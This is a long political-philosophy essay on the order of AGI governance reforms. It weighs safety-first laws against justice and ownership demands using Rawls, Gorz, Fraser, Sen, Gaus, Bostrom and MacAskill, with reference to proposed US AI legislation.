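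Rawls (1981) argues in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that a government may not deny a group its political liberties because the group might use them to block policies needed for growth, even if the people who lose these liberties would themselves gain from the growth. A government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of another basic liberty. It may still regulate a liberty so that everyone can use it, as a chairman does by deciding who speaks next. On this view, a government could not take away workers' freedom of association to win a race to AGI, even if the workers ended up richer.

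But Rawls kept the list of basic liberties short because he thought every addition risked weakening the protection of the most essential ones. The list covers freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rule of law. A share of the profits from AGI falls under his second, lower-ranked principle, not under the basic liberties.

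Lexical priority therefore does not support settling the ownership of AGI before its safety. It might support the opposite order, since a law against engineered pandemics protects the integrity of the person, and people must be alive to use any liberty. But it rules out sacrificing basic liberties for economic gains. It also seems to rule out Bostrom's sum of future lives as a reason to suspend those liberties, although Rawls's examples are about growth and conscription, not human survival.

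Rawls required this priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", which exist when a society could establish the basic liberties and let people exercise them fully if the political will existed. These conditions depend on the society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth, which need not be especially great. Rawls thought the United States met them. He treated whether the political will existed as a separate question, and saw creating it as part of the task of politics.

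A senator who says that the votes aren't there has therefore shown only that her colleagues are unwilling, which is not enough to show that conditions are unfavourable in Rawls's sense. A country with too few working courts to hear appeals against automated decisions would have a better excuse for delay.

Rawls added that unequal liberties must be acceptable to those who have less liberty, and that we should judge the arrangement from their position. This is close to King's complaint about the timetable. A defender of postponement would have to show that the people who wait could accept it, and not only that the total benefit was large.

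### The Justice-First Pluralist Framework

*Artificial General Intelligence and Planetary Justice* (2025), an article in the journal *Challenges*, applies lexical priority to AGI. Its Justice-First Pluralist Framework has three premises.

1. Economic and technological models are never neutral. Each contains assumptions about fairness, responsibility and acceptable risk.
2. AGI affects the economy, society and the environment, so it raises questions of justice in all of them.
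3. Justice is lexically prior to efficiency.

They conclude that justice has to shape the governance of AGI from the start and cannot be a correction that comes later.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and a supporter of the safety-first view could accept that premise. One can put survival first without putting output ahead of fairness. The authors themselves treat a stable environment as a precondition of justice, much as Ord treats survival.

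The paper also describes three "paradoxes", although "trade-offs" might be a better word. The first is that greater efficiency can increase environmental damage. If AGI makes computing cheaper, people use more of it, and total energy use can rise even though each task needs less. The second is that fairness in one place can depend on harm elsewhere, for instance when a rich country shares the benefits of AI fairly among its own citizens but relies on badly paid miners abroad. The third is that coordination tends to concentrate power. This matters directly for safety laws, because an authority that can inspect every frontier laboratory and halt its work has a great deal of power, whatever its intentions.

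To find out how often all the demands of justice could be met together, the authors ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing the inputs at random thousands of times and counting the results. Each run has three inputs:

- A, the efficiency of AGI, drawn from a lognormal distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.4, so that the middle value is about 1.35;
- H, the quality of governance, drawn from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and centres on 0.5;
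- ξ, the extent to which harm falls on outsiders, drawn from a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which also lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of about 0.29.

Three formulas turn these inputs into scores:

Ecological load: E = A^1.2 × (1 + 2ξ) × (1 − 0.5H)

Fairness: S = H × (1 − ξ) ÷ (1 + e^(1 − A))

Legitimacy: Λ = H

A run counts as just if E is at most 10, S is at least 0.3 and Λ is at least 0.4. The share of runs that passed all three tests is 14% in the main text, about 12% in the appendix and 8–15% in the conclusion. Assuming that efficiency tends to go with more harm to outsiders, and good governance with less, lowered the share from 12% to 9%.

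These percentages come from stylised formulas and chosen thresholds, so they are not estimates of how likely a just future is. In a middling run, with A at 1.35, H at 0.5 and ξ at 0.26, the ecological load is about 1.6, far below the limit of 10, and legitimacy passes at 0.5. The run still fails because fairness is only 0.22. Even if outsiders suffered no harm, fairness would be 0.29 and the run would fail. Average governance cannot reach the chosen fairness threshold at that level of efficiency.

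The reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the main text, 72% of runs exceed the ecological limit, but in the baseline in an appendix table, 0.2% do. The printed formula agrees much better with the appendix. The three printed formulas imply that a little over 22% of runs should pass, because nearly every run that is fair enough also passes the other two tests. Lowering the fairness threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise that to about 47%, so just outcomes would look about twice as common even though nothing in the modeled world had changed.

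The authors call the thresholds illustrative, say they calibrated nothing to real data, and present the exercise as a demonstration that such conflicts can be studied formally. The simulation does show that several demands are harder to meet together than one at a time. But the authors go too far when they write that the findings "verify the justice-first hypothesis". No run contains a catastrophe or a first reform followed by a second, so the simulation cannot compare a narrow law now with a broader one later.

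Their remarks on "second-best" justice are more useful for that comparison. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they accept that institutions often have to settle for partial progress, as long as the result meets a threshold of fairness, so their position is less absolute than its name suggests. They and a pragmatist could both support an imperfect law and disagree only about how high the threshold should be and whether institutions must meet it from the beginning.

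The authors' own minimum standard is high, however. Their framework has five "pillars" (fair distribution, people's real freedoms, equal relations, fair procedures and enforceable ethical standards), and they call each one a necessary condition of just governance. A law that met all five would look a lot like the complete package that Congress has been unable to pass.

### Who describes the danger

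AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to how advocates of long-term safety set their priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they have three complaints about the arguments built on those risks.

They call the first technological determinism. People talk about AGI as though it were certain to arrive, so they discuss only how to make it safe, not whether anyone should build it. This fairly describes some company executives, but not Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence because they think governments can stop it. The paper's description of AGI as speculative has also held up less well than the rest of its argument, now that a leading developer wants a legally required waiting period before one model helps to build the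 next.

Their second complaint is about false precision. The probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts to judge something that has never happened, so nobody can check it the way they could check the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times. Multiplying even a 1% chance by an almost unlimited number of future people then gives an expected harm that outweighs any present injustice.

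I think this is a good objection to Bostrom's argument from 10^16 future lives, but a much weaker one to the argument from people alive today. Governments regularly have to act on expert judgement when they have no data on how often an event occurs. Loi and colleagues also rely on such judgement when they call a collapse that begins with human rights violations "comparably plausible" to one caused by misaligned AI.

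The third complaint is that a policy against extinction can falsely seem politically neutral because almost everybody opposes extinction. Dignity and fair treatment are harder to quantify, so they are left out of the calculation without anyone having argued that they matter less. Another part of the complaint is that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it does not threaten their business. Amodei's proposed restrictions on frontier developers make that harder to believe, although Sacks would reply that the restrictions hurt smaller rivals more.

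One hope is that AI itself will deliver the postponed reforms. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "tempting plan" to make sure that superintelligent AI is aligned and then rely on it to solve our other problems. They think this makes sense in many cases, but they also say that some problems will arrive before such help does and that work on some solutions must start well in advance. The distribution of power over AI seems to be such a problem, because it will affect whose problems the AI works on.

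*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares how two company leaders describe the future in essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The title refers to the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the study of science and society for a shared picture of a desirable future that institutions promote until its assumptions seem natural. Barkett found the same four moves in both essays. Both writers distance themselves from AI hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AGI as the next stage of history, and they mention risks without letting them change the forecast. They also describe a future that people could hardly reach without companies like theirs, while saying almost nothing about commercial interests.

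If readers come to see AGI as the next stage of history, asking who should own it seems pointless. Barkett notes that the essays leave out other ways of governing AGI rather than arguing against them. People in poor countries appear mostly as beneficiaries. Amodei, for example, imagines AI-driven growth bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within a decade, but the people there have no part in deciding what to build or which risks to accept.

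Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that the analysis does not show whether readers were persuaded. Both essays are mainly about the benefits of AI, so they are not arguments for putting safety first. Barkett also treats Amodei's modesty as a way of gaining authority, which leaves a company leader few acceptable ways to write about the future. But Barkett does say that a genuine concession would narrow the claims that follow it. Amodei's 2026 proposal does better by a similar standard, because it would give outsiders a legal power to stop his company.

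Writers on African policy have raised the question of authorship more directly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists the safety institutes that the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up after the first international AI safety summit. Africa still had no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy, even though some of the risks fall more heavily on poorer countries. The paper connects this absence to a long history of colonial states, and later technology companies, undermining African sovereignty.

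*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) places some of the responsibility on African governments. Most have no national AI strategy, and the strategies it examines tend to emphasise economic opportunity, with little on the dangers of advanced AI. A few actors are now setting up institutions and standards that may be hard to change later. The paper therefore argues that African governments should join international safety forums while they can still influence the rules.

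Neither paper asks anyone to postpone safety. The Californian unions want lawmakers to address a different problem now, whereas these authors want Africans to help write the safety rules. Someone who puts safety first could largely accept that without changing the order of reform, by giving African states seats and votes in the bodies that set the standards. Adding those states would be much harder after the bodies had settled their membership and methods.

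### If the catastrophe comes first

Anyone who makes this case has to answer the argument from survival. A movement that holds out for everything may lose a protection it could have had. Suppose senators who care about labour rights vote down a narrow law against biological attacks because it does nothing for workers. The broader package then fails too, and an attack follows. Workers would be among the dead, and the poorest would probably have had the least chance to protect themselves.

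Birmingham is a poor parallel. The clergymen were defending public order, which King called a "negative peace", and they could not claim that segregation was keeping black residents alive. A law that prevented an engineered pandemic would protect everyone, including the people waiting for other reforms.

I think this defeats the strictest justice-first view, on which no safety law is acceptable until the institutions behind it are fair. It weakens King's argument much less. The danger of catastrophe is a reason to accept the protection, but not every condition attached to it. The Birmingham movement's mistake, if it was one, was to stop demonstrating in return for a promise. Unions can support a narrow safety law and keep campaigning for their own bills. They have reason to resist any clause that takes away a means of getting more. Trahan's proposal to let stronger state laws survive would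 remove one such clause from the FRONTIER Act.

Loi and colleagues also suggest in reply that an unjust society may be unable to keep itself safe. In their account, human rights violations erode democracy, which makes cooperation fail and leaves the world unable to deal with threats to its existence. They think advocates of long-term safety neglect this risk because it is harder to model than an AI system escaping control, though they accept that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

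The route from rights violations to disaster has three steps, and each could fail. Cooperation also does not always require democracy, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons. If each step followed from the one before it half the time, a violation of rights would lead to disaster in one case out of eight. That would still be a very high risk for a disaster of this size, and violations of rights are already happening.

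The reply works better for some rights than for others. A catastrophe is less likely if engineers can report a dangerous model without losing their jobs, journalists can publish what those engineers tell them, and courts can order a company to hand over its records. The same protections help people demand a share of the gains afterwards. It is much harder to show that dividing those gains equally would prevent a catastrophe.

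That suggests a less demanding minimum than the five pillars, closer to Rawls's short list of liberties. A legislature could more safely postpone dividing the gains if the people waiting kept their votes, their right to organise and their access to the courts. Unlike the Birmingham movement, they would then have some way to enforce the promise.

Congress may not offer even that much. Rawls would blame the legislators who lacked the will, but blaming them does not settle how a senator should vote on the bill in front of her. If the bill would save lives and take nothing from the people who have to wait, she has little reason to refuse it. If it would save lives but remove those people's means of pressing for more, she has to weigh the lives it might save against the chance that the other reforms will never come.

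## The case for first steps that make later reform easier

A law that saves lives may also weaken the people who want further reform, as the FRONTIER Act would if it stopped states from making their own rules. Such a law could just as well strengthen them. Some reformers therefore accept limited laws but choose among them mainly by what further reform each would make possible.

Suppose two bills would prevent the same number of accidents at AI laboratories. One requires the companies to send confidential reports to a federal office. The other lets the engineers elect safety representatives who can read the reports and stop the work. After ten years, the second bill would have given many people practice in overruling a company, and some of them would probably want to do the same on other questions. Reformers who want a first step to make later reform easier would therefore prefer the second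 bill.

### Gorz, Fraser and Akbar

The idea comes from André Gorz, an Austrian-born writer in France who influenced socialists and environmentalists. The left had long disagreed about reform. Rosa Luxemburg argued that people who chose legislation in place of revolution would end up with a reformed capitalism instead of socialism. But a movement that refuses every reform does nothing for people who need help now. In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), Gorz proposed "non-reformist reforms". Jacobin's *André Gorz’s Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021) explains that these were meant to help people immediately while building their strength for a larger struggle.

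Gorz required that the people who demand the reform carry it out or control it themselves, and that it create "new centers of democratic power". These could be in factories, universities and towns as well as in parliament. Even a generous pension increase would meet neither condition if civil servants designed it and paid it out.

One of Gorz's examples was a movement demanding half a million new homes a year. He thought nobody could tell whether this was a non-reformist reform without knowing how the government would build the homes. If it subsidised private builders, families would be housed, but the builders would become richer and more influential. Taking over the land and building the homes as a public service would house just as many families and give landowners and builders less say over housing afterwards.

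The American philosopher Nancy Fraser drew a related distinction in a 1995 article, *From Redistribution to Recognition?*. Affirmative remedies correct an unfair outcome without changing the arrangements that produced it, while transformative remedies change those arrangements. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*, an essay in the journal Logos, illustrates this with American poverty policy. Public assistance gives poor people a little money but does not address the causes of their poverty. A transformative remedy would change who owns what and how people divide the work, so that fewer people became poor.

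One sign of an affirmative remedy is that the government has to keep repeating it. Fraser thought this repetition did political damage, because voters who see the same people receive help every year may start to think of them as deficient or greedy.

In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), a debate with the German philosopher Axel Honneth, Fraser placed Gorz's reforms between the two kinds of remedy. She considered an unconditional basic income, which looks affirmative because it leaves ownership unchanged. But if the payment were large enough to live on, workers could turn down bad jobs and employers would have to offer better terms. A small payment might instead subsidise low wages. Workers would also have this bargaining power only while employers needed them. If AGI ended that need, people living on a basic income would depend on whoever paid it.

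The American law professor Amna Akbar gives a fuller recent account in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023). She defines a non-reformist reform as one that undermines the present political and economic order while pointing towards a fundamentally different one, and that draws on and builds the strength of ordinary people's organisations. In her account, campaigners for such reforms differ from liberal reformers because they look beyond what law can achieve, accept open conflict where liberals prefer neutrality, try to shift the balance of power, and build mass organisations that prepare people to govern.

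Akbar illustrates ordinary reform with the police bill that Democrats in Congress introduced in June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd. It banned chokeholds and set up a national register of police misconduct, but it also committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the police. The House passed it within weeks, but the Senate never did. Akbar sets out a critical reading, in which the Democrats knew that the bill would fail and used it to slow the protests and deflect the demand to cut police budgets, though one could also see the bill as protest forcing politicians to act.

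The events fit both readings, but her warning would hold even if the sponsors were sincere. Protesters who believe that Congress is dealing with a problem may stop protesting, whatever its members intend. Akbar cites the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen, who thought that reforms give hope to people in difficulty and so can turn them into defenders of the system. Mathiesen also accepted that renouncing reform could paralyse a movement, so it needs a way to tell good reforms from bad ones.

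Nobody has made a precise test for which first steps make later reform easier. People can still disagree about which demands meet Gorz's definition, as Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary* points out. LPE Project's *What Does Critical Race Theory Teach Us About Non-Reformist Reforms?*, a contribution to the discussion of Akbar's article, advises reformers to study the conditions they want to change rather than look for a formula.

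People with the opposite aims can use the same strategy. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible might support a modest federal transparency law that overrode state laws, because it would then have one legislature to lobby instead of fifty. That would also be a limited reform chosen because it shifts power and makes a larger change easier. Anyone who applies the test has to ask who gains power and what they would use it for.

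### A transparency duty and public computing power

In Fraser's terms, the FRONTIER Act's duties to publish information and report incidents are an affirmative remedy, since the same people would still own the same companies. Whether these duties could meet Gorz's conditions depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. As introduced, the bill gives the commerce secretary new power and takes some power away from the states. Engineers, unions and the public would learn more than they do now but would gain no new power to act on what they learn.

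The legal scholar Zohra Ahmed, in *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform*, shows that demands of the same kind can make later reform easier or harder. Campaigners who want to abolish prisons would probably reject a rule requiring stenographers at grand jury hearings in American criminal courts, because it would put more money into courts that they want to make unnecessary. But a group that supports deaf and disabled prisoners won a federal rule guaranteeing them video calls. Ahmed treats that gain differently because it lets prisoners communicate, which means they can also organise.

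She also helped start a programme that sent volunteers to watch court proceedings in New York. The organisers expected judges and prosecutors to behave better with an audience. Watching politicised the volunteers, but the court staff got used to them, and the volunteers grew tired of watching when no campaign used what they saw. AI incident reporting could easily become routine in the same way, with companies filing reports on time and nobody prepared to use them.

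A few additions would bring a transparency law closer to Gorz's standard without making it worse at preventing accidents. Congress could let employees see their own company's incident reports and protect those who discuss them in public. The Great American AI Act's proposed disclosure rule on layoffs is also promising. A union could use those disclosures in wage negotiations or present them to a state legislature considering a law on dismissals.

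Public ownership of computing power looks like a stronger candidate. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so the chips' owners have a great deal of influence over who can build AGI. A government takeover of most of a country's AI data centres would be transformative in Fraser's sense. A small public cluster alongside much larger private ones would be affirmative, because it would give university researchers some of the computing power they lack without changing the leading companies' position. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, which will probably be of this smaller kind.

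Even a complete takeover might not satisfy Gorz. If ministers bought the data centres and rented them back to the same companies, those companies would still decide what to train. If ministers decided instead, the people who had campaigned for public ownership might have no more say than before. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who revived Gorz's term for the campaign against prisons, wanted changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control through criminalization". A government that controlled most of the country's computing power could use it for surveillance and widen that net considerably. To meet Gorz's conditions, the takeover would need something like an elected board, with places for workers and real power to refuse projects.

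Someone who puts safety first would worry instead that a public cluster might become one more competitor in the race. A measure can shift power to ordinary people and still make a catastrophe more likely. Conversely, a rule requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences would be well worth passing, even though it would do almost nothing for anyone's bargaining power. Gorz's test is most useful for choosing between measures that protect people about equally well, or between two versions of the same measure.

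Choosing first steps that make later reform easier is also a way to decide where to put effort. Ahmed's students often ask whether they can make courts fairer now and dismantle them later, and she answers that time and energy are limited. Her answer depends on campaigners being able to tell in advance which victories will strengthen them. In the past, first steps have sometimes built support for the next one and sometimes used it up.

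### Sen and Simmons on the need for a destination

Gorz, Fraser and Akbar all judge a step partly by where it leads, so they need at least a rough idea of where they want to go. Gorz wanted socialism. Akbar asks for less agreement, since she thinks people with different visions of the future can take some steps together. Amartya Sen goes further and argues that people don't need a picture of the ideal.

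In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that identifying a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two imperfect ones. It isn't necessary because people can compare the two directly, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains. Campaigners against slavery did not think abolition would make the world perfectly just, and they did not have to agree on what a perfectly just world would be like.

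Identifying the ideal isn't enough either, because an option that resembles the ideal more closely may still be worse. In Sen's example, a person who prefers red wine to white may well prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

He also doubted that reasonable people would ever agree on the ideal. He imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is too poor to have any other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim. People who argue about who should own AGI make much the same claims on behalf of whoever would use it best, the world's poor, and the companies that built it. If a legislature had to settle this dispute before passing a law on incident reports, it would delay the law for a very long time.

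A. John Simmons argued in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that reformers need to know which improvements lead towards full justice. In his view, a policy succeeds only if it helps a society move towards full justice, or at least does not make full justice harder to achieve. Reformers may therefore have to leave a serious injustice in place for a while if removing it now would prevent greater improvements later.

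Suppose a licensing law would halve the number of serious AI accidents but also give two companies permanent control of the technology. The country may well be more just the day after the law passes, by Sen's comparison. But lawmakers should hesitate on Simmons's view, because the country may never become more just than that.

Sen could reply that a comparison between two laws can include what each is likely to lead to, and that a lawmaker doesn't have to know what perfect justice is to see that permanent control by two companies would be bad. This answers much of the objection. The remaining disagreement is about how far ahead to look, and how detailed an idea of the long-term goal that requires.

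Simmons's view can also lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that people suffering an injustice should put up with it for the sake of a better society they may never see. Martin Luther King's complaint about people who set the timetable for someone else's freedom applies here too, even though the idealist is now the one asking for patience.

### Two reforms that depend on each other

Whether a reform is a step towards the ideal or away from it may depend on which other reforms are already in place. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about this, the theorem of the second best. Suppose an economy would be as efficient as possible if it met every condition on a list, but something prevents it from meeting one of them. Then meeting all the others is, in general, no longer the best it can do, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

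For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river usually produces less than competing firms would, to keep the price up, and so pollutes less. If a government breaks up the monopoly but cannot control pollution, it removes one fault and makes the other worse. Whether the result is an improvement depends on which fault mattered more.

The same thing can happen with laws on AGI. In the invented figures below, reform A is strict licensing of frontier developers, and reform B is a set of limits on concentrated ownership. A higher score means a more just society overall.

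| Reforms in force | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Only A (strict licensing) | 3 |
| Only B (limits on concentrated ownership) | 6 |
| Both | 10 |

Licensing alone lowers the score from 5 to 3. Perhaps only two companies can afford to comply, so the others leave and those two end up owning nearly everything. If limits on ownership are already in force, the same licensing law raises the score from 6 to 10, because no company can use its licence to take over the market. The ownership limits also help more when combined with licensing, adding 7 points instead of 1.

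Counting reforms would give the wrong answer here, because a country with licensing alone (A) is worse off than a country with neither reform, even though it has one more feature of the ideal. Someone who followed Sen and compared the options directly would do well, because they would reject A at first, accept B, and then accept A once B was in place.

Suppose that Congress is willing to pass only A this year. Someone who compared only the scores would refuse it, because A lowers the score from 5 to 3. A follower of Simmons might accept that fall if it made B easier to pass, perhaps because voters were alarmed to see two companies owning everything, but she would refuse if the two companies would be rich enough to stop B. The table cannot show which is more likely, because it scores each arrangement without estimating a country's chances of getting from one to another.

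If B alone scored 4 instead of 6, each reform would make things worse by itself. A legislature that passed one reform at a time, and only when it improved things, would stay at 5, even though passing both together would raise the score to 10. Interactions of this kind are the best argument for passing a large package like the original Great American AI Act rather than eleven separate bills.

The figures are illustrative, and the 3 is the first one to question. If licensing greatly reduced the danger of a catastrophe, A alone might score 8, and it would be foolish to refuse it because of who owned the companies. David Sacks's warning about regulatory capture would then be a reason to pass B as well. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that reforms can interact in this way, but anyone who uses their theorem against a particular law still has to show that the law's effects depend on something missing.

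### Gaus's rugged landscape

Two yes-or-no choices about institutions give four possible societies, and a legislator can compare them all, but ten such choices give 1,024. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus pictured such possibilities as a landscape. Each point is a possible society, its height represents how just that society would be, and neighbouring points have similar institutions.

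If each institution's effect doesn't depend on the others, the landscape has a single smooth peak, like Mount Fuji. Every step upward then leads towards the top, so reformers can follow Sen's advice without thinking about the summit. The more the institutions affect one another, the more rugged the landscape becomes.

Gaus drew on models from biology that show how quickly this gets difficult. At the extreme, every institution affects every other so strongly that the heights are effectively random. Each of the 1,024 societies has ten neighbours that differ from it in one institution, and it is a local peak if it is higher than all ten. Any of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so each society has a 1 in 11 chance of being a local peak, and the landscape should have about 93 of them (1,024 ÷ 11). A legislature that changed one institution at a time, and accepted only improvements,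 would probably stop at one of the 92 or so peaks that are not the highest.

That seems to favour Simmons, but Gaus did not think an ideal would be much help in a random landscape either, because people who knew where the summit was would still know nothing about the ground in between. An ideal is useful only on moderately rugged ground. There, people can judge societies much like their own fairly well, but their judgement gets worse as the differences increase. So they may face what Gaus called "the Choice", between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal that lies in another direction. He thought that people who always chose the ideal would be giving up justice they could have for an ideal they knew little about, which is the tyranny in his title.

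A society with AGI would differ from the present one in work, income, education and defence all at once, so it is distant in Gaus's sense, even if it is only a few years away. AGI would also change how just a given arrangement is. A basic income that strengthened workers in 2026 might leave them dependent once employers no longer needed them. Reformers therefore cannot count on a local improvement remaining one, and they have even less reason to trust a detailed plan for a society with AGI.

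Gaus's own answer was an open society in which groups with different ideals explore different parts of the landscape and learn from one another. In American AI policy, this supports letting California and Texas write different laws. The approach is much less attractive for risks where one group's failed experiment could kill everybody else.

### How writers on AI have answered

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to give policy advice without choosing an end goal. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's existing policy views, whatever they are. Suppose someone now gives economic equality an emphasis of X, and superintelligence would bring special circumstances Y. The aim is to find a function, f_Y(X), that gives the emphasis the same person should place on equality in those circumstances. They call this a "vector field"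 approach because it gives a direction of change for every starting view, like a weather map with an arrow at every point.

For instance, one senator might give equality 2 out of 10 and another 7. If the function adds 2, they should move to 4 and 9. They still disagree by 5 points, but both now rate equality higher. The method yields general advice only if such patterns exist. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the function would be no more than a "lookup table" if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology.

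They think some patterns do exist, and group the resulting aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes avoiding a race in which developers neglect safety, because almost everyone would lose from a disaster. Allocation includes giving everyone a share of the benefits, partly because everyone would be exposed to the risk.

The main difficulty is turning these arrows into votes. If current policy stands at 5, the senator who has moved from 2 to 4 still wants less emphasis on equality, while the one who has moved from 7 to 9 wants more. Considering each arrow separately can also mislead when reforms interact. Stricter licensing of developers and wider ownership may both be good directions, but a country that starts with neither and adopts only stricter licensing goes from 5 to 3 in the table above. Bostrom and colleagues say that turning their aims into concrete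 policies needs further work, and much of that work would be finding out which aims depend on each other.

Other writers think AI policy should pay more attention to its end goal. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who also worked on the vector field approach, named "AI ideal governance" as a field of study in a 2018 research agenda. The field covers what institutions and norms ought to govern advanced AI, for example what a laboratory committed to safety would put in its constitution.

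The charge that blueprints for an ideal society are dangerous goes back to Karl Popper. Their defenders reply that a blueprint can protect people's freedom to live differently and can be revised. They add that hopeful pictures of the future motivate some people more than warnings do. Their best argument is that the kind of future people want affects what governments should do now. If people want machines to take over only the dull jobs, companies should build AI that works alongside people. If people want machines to do all the work, the government should prepare something like a basic income.

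Critics object that nobody knows enough about a world with AGI to design its institutions. A courtier from a thousand years ago could hardly have designed a modern electoral commission, and AGI may change the world at least as much. Defenders of planning reply that a broad aim can survive some surprises, and that planning helps people find out what they value even if they never carry out the plan. Both points are reasonable, but they support rough plans much more than detailed ones. A broad aim such as "machines should do the dull work" leaves most questions about power and ownership open.

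William MacAskill's proposal requires less knowledge of the destination. His *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, recommends aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, lost hikers may not know where to go, but they can see that it makes sense to climb to higher ground and look around. Toby Ord's Long Reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill rejects both utopian plans and the habit of fixing urgent problems one at a time.

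MacAskill lists some goods that a society would want whatever its final aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He compares them to the primary goods that John Rawls thought every rational person would want. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures open and making collective decisions in ways that favor better arguments.

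Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society certain of a future 40% as good as that would fall short, even if everyone in it lived well. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify. Few people would want to live there, so the added requirement of very low catastrophic risk is important.

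MacAskill's case for looking beyond survival in *Better Futures* (2025) is partly arithmetic. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2%, of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But he thinks improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, so he concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

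MacAskill's ranking depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. If a free, healthy and prosperous world would instead be 90% as good as possible, removing the risk would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. The 10% reflects his view that even a world without today's obvious evils could fall far short of the best one. Readers who doubt that have much less reason to accept his ranking.

The most common complaint about viatopia is that it is too vague to guide anyone. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that the idea was "slightly vacuous". MacAskill agreed that it is mainly a framework but thought it still led to different advice. People who simply tackle the clearest evils might rush towards superintelligence to cure diseases, whereas someone aiming for viatopia would accept slower cures to avoid locking in a terrible future.

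A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* pointed out that piecemeal reformers already pursue most of the goods on MacAskill's list, and asked for examples where his approach differs from theirs. The commenter also suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be the best route to viatopia. Another reader replied that a market can be efficient even when one person has everything and eight billion are miserable, so reaching viatopia might depend mostly on radical redistribution.

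That exchange shows that the list leaves out fair ownership and a fair division of the gains. A country where two companies owned almost everything could still have all five of MacAskill's goods. He also wants the institutions of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, and in that country this stability could protect the companies.

MacAskill would not welcome that result. He told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power widely, because a single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and few equals to point out the mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues are more willing to consider concentrating power. They suggest that it might make sense to prefer a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, if that actor could use it to prevent a global catastrophe. They might therefore see a licensing law that left one company far ahead of the rest as a useful first step, while MacAskill might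 see it as dangerous.

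## Are the trade-offs unavoidable, and who decides them?

MacAskill and Bostrom could still disagree about concentrated power even if Congress had unlimited time and every country had a vote. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AGI project is also strong enough to do other things that people might badly want to prevent. Anyone who wants both to stop such projects reliably and to spread power widely has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and more money or goodwill would not remove this conflict.

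Many trade-offs arise only because time or money is short. A Senate committee with one free afternoon may have to choose between a hearing on biological attacks and a hearing on workers fired by software. The two subjects don't conflict, and with a second afternoon the committee could hold both hearings. To show that a shortage caused a trade-off, one would look for a fixed budget or timetable, and for signs that one issue got less when the other got more.

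Negotiators can also create a trade-off by leaving somebody out. Suppose AI companies accept audits in return for a ban on state labour laws, and no union takes part in the talks. It then seems that workers must give up protection for the sake of safety, though audits don't require this. To find out whether a trade-off arose this way, one can check whether the terms change once the missing people take part, and whether there is a version that they and the original negotiators would all accept.

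It can be hard to tell whether a real trade-off was avoidable. In June 2026, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reported that unions and consumer groups had written to congressional leaders opposing the Great American AI Act because they expected it to stop states from regulating AI. Trahan's later outline lets stronger state laws survive, which suggests that federal safety rules never needed such a ban. But the ban may have been necessary to win Republican votes, which Democrats will need less in January. If so, the trade-off came from a shortage of votes that an election later eased.

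### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

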